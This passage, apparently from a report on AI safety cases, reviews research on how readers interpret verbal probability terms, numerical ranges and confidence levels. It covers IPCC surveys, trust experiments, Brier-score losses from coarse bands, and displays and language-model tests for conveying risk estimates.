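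Policymakers may not notice when they misread a term. After the 2014 survey, Verma, Howgego and Padma asked IPCC authors whether the panel should change its language. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need. He said officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". But someone who reads "very unlikely" as 30% has no reason to object, because the sentence still makes sense to them. Asking the officials to write down the probability they thought each term meant would have been a better test.

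Some evidence suggests that professionals can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a 2004 to 2011 trial in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit added figures to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some staff at first objected to the figures, especially percentages, because they might look like scientific measurements. According to the analyst who promoted the change, the staff got used to it and paid more attention to the judgments behind the figures. This is one participant's account of one unit, without a comparison group.

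### What a confidence level does to a likelihood

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of scientists who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth assessment. Each scientist was asked what probability range they understood by "likely" and by "very unlikely", with the terms sometimes paired with high confidence and sometimes with medium confidence.

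Under the IPCC's definitions, the confidence level should not change the probability range that a likelihood term stands for. But the scientists gave wider ranges, with both ends closer to 50%, when confidence was medium rather than high. For "likely", 50% of their ranges lay inside the official one when confidence was high, but only 18% did when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. If these scientists treat confidence and likelihood as connected, readers with less training will probably do so too.

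Kause and colleagues contrast this result with Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's model of nested ranges, in which people have more confidence in a wider range. The two may be compatible. A scientist with only medium confidence in 0–10% could reasonably widen it to a range they would defend themselves, as the model predicts for someone who wants more confidence.

This creates a risk for a developer that reports ranges at two confidence levels. The team in the running example could write that a real attacker's chance of success is 0–1% with medium confidence and 0–6% with high confidence. A reader who automatically widens the first range is allowing for doubt about the volunteers that the second range already covers. Stating the assumption behind each range should make this mistake less likely, but Kause and colleagues did not test statements that included ranges or reasons.

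Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should leave out the confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low. In the same survey, only 12% of the scientists chose the answer "I would not use a confidence statement" for this case. Most apparently preferred to give a confidence level anyway. A safety team might feel the same pressure to attach one to its claim about real attackers instead of reporting only "limited evidence, low agreement".

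Even a correctly assigned grade can leave readers unsure what it covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on a 2014 IPCC summary, quotes a sentence saying that the warming that would trigger tipping points is uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The words "medium confidence" follow in brackets and could apply to the second claim or to both. In a safety case, the sentence "all 200 attempts failed, so real attackers would rarely succeed (moderate confidence)" would have the same fault, because the test result and the prediction should have different grades.

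### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Developers may worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, one group read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

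Across the four experiments, giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and made no clear difference to trust in its source. The vague statement lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The word "estimated" did not lower trust in either, nor did it make people think the number was uncertain.

The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a divisive subject in the UK. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did.

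Van der Bles and colleagues also tested real news readers by varying an article on the BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less than other readers did. These readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a more suspicious audience.

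*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read a statement that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one version added a range of 10–34%. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty without quantifying it reduced trust in both.

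A second survey, of 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had a similarly small effect for projections of deaths. This matters for safety cases, which are mostly about the future. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

In these experiments, "verbal uncertainty" meant only a statement that a number might be wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about defined terms such as "very unlikely", but they are evidence against using sentences like "there is some uncertainty about whether the volunteers represent real attackers". A developer could replace that sentence with its analysts' estimates for a real attacker, which ranged from 0.55% to 12.2%.

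The experiments also used sources with no obvious stake in the answer. But readers might suspect that a company that wants to sell its model chose the range to suit itself. Readers ought to trust an estimate less if the evidence about attackers is weak, as van der Bles and colleagues accept for numbers in general, so a developer should not aim for as much trust as possible.

### How readers treat a range

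Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some participants took a range as a sign of its author's honesty and competence, while others took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A developer therefore can't assume that everyone will think better of it for honestly giving a range.

Readers seem to respond less to the width of a range than they should. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and readers did not find the wider versions clearly more uncertain. Readers trusted the narrowest range slightly more than the original, but they did not trust the widest one less. This is probably because most people don't know whether 142,000 is a wide range for unemployment. Similarly, the ranges 0–1% and 0–6% could seem equally reassuring to someone who does not know that the best decision changes at 0.75%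 and again at 2%. A safety case should include those thresholds beside the range.

Readers do notice the width of a range when they have to give one of their own. In the 2009 university study, people who saw narrow ranges took "very likely" to span 11 points on average, compared with 23 for people who saw the IPCC's wider ranges. This suggests that readers can notice how wide a range is without knowing what the width implies.

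Readers who are given a range don't simply take its midpoint. When the 2009 participants saw a range beside the word, their median estimate was 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely", while the midpoints of the IPCC's ranges are about 17% and 5%. The comparison is rough because some participants saw narrower ranges, but the estimates again lean towards 50%. A reader with this habit would place a rare harm near the upper end of the range or beyond it, which looks cautious, but would also underestimate a harm described as "very likely".

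Including a best estimate with the range may help preserve readers' trust in the number. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range on its own significantly reduced that trust, but a range with a central figure did not. The two analysts in the running example have no agreed central figure, and inventing one to reassure readers would be misleading. The developer may therefore have to give the range alone and accept some loss of trust.

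### What coarse bands cost in accuracy

Forecasters may also lose information when they put probabilities into words. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of political events can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, while people asked to list probability terms usually come up with only five or six. The US intelligence scale has seven terms.

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, gives a measure of the loss. If the right probability is p and the forecaster rounds it to m, the expected score gets worse by

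(m − p)².

Suppose a forecaster correctly puts an event at 6%. The US term "very unlikely" covers 5–20%, so a reader who takes the midpoint will use 12.5%. This raises the expected score from 0.0564 to 0.0606, which is about 7% worse. The same substitution barely changes the expected score for a correct forecast of 12%, which is close to the midpoint. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 1% to 99% and the forecaster knew each one exactly, rounding them all to the midpoints of the US bands would make the average score about 2% worse.

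Skilled forecasters lose the most from rounding. Someone who cannot tell a 6% event from a 12% one loses little, and may even gain if the differences between their numbers are mostly noise. A precise number can also be inaccurate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident compared with how often they are right.

These calculations are much less useful for catastrophes than for events that happen often enough to score. Suppose a cyberattack has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, and a reader takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 0.5%, the middle of the IPCC's range. The Brier score would worsen by only 0.000025, too little to detect, but the reader would overestimate the expected damage from such attacks by a factor of 5,000. A scale that does well in a forecasting tournament can therefore still be far too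 coarse for rare harms.

### Displays for executives and tests for language models

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues recommended that safety teams use pictures, supported by words and numbers, to communicate confidence to decision-makers with little technical training, such as executives and regulators. Their first example is a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of a safety case's evidence, the quality of its argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. The calculated confidence in the example is low, which they expect would prompt an executive to ask questions.

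Separate ratings show which part of the case is weak, but an executive with three good ratings and one bad one still has to decide how much the bad one matters. Some executives might average the four, although a serious doubt about the volunteers could overturn the claim even if the other ratings are good.

The second example is a curve showing how probable different amounts of harm are. It would give an executive much more information than a statement such as "there is a 10% risk". Barrett and colleagues admit that they could not produce such a curve in their own analysis of the cyber safety case. The 200 attempts could provide the data for a curve covering similar volunteers, but a curve for real attackers would present a guess about their abilities as if it were a measurement.

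Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to state the chance that a harm will happen rather than the chance that it won't. They cite medical evidence that patients are more willing to accept a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% have them. A developer following this advice would write that up to 6% of real attempts might succeed, not that at least 94% would fail.

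They did not test either display. They recommend randomised trials with different groups of readers, and say that the people who designed a display should not help collect the feedback. A trial could give regulators the same safety case with either a diagram, a range or a verbal grade, then ask what probability they inferred and whether they would approve the model. It should include some cases with a hidden flaw, because a display that makes every case easier to approve would do harm.

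Language models need similar tests, because people now use them to write and review safety documents. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models replace the experts who give estimates over several rounds. Such a model has to interpret the wording of each claim before it can assign a probability. Several copies of one model may give similar answers because they all misread "unlikely" in the same way. A developer could check for this by giving the model the same claims with and without printed ranges, as Wintle and colleagues did with people, and comparing its answers with the official definitions.
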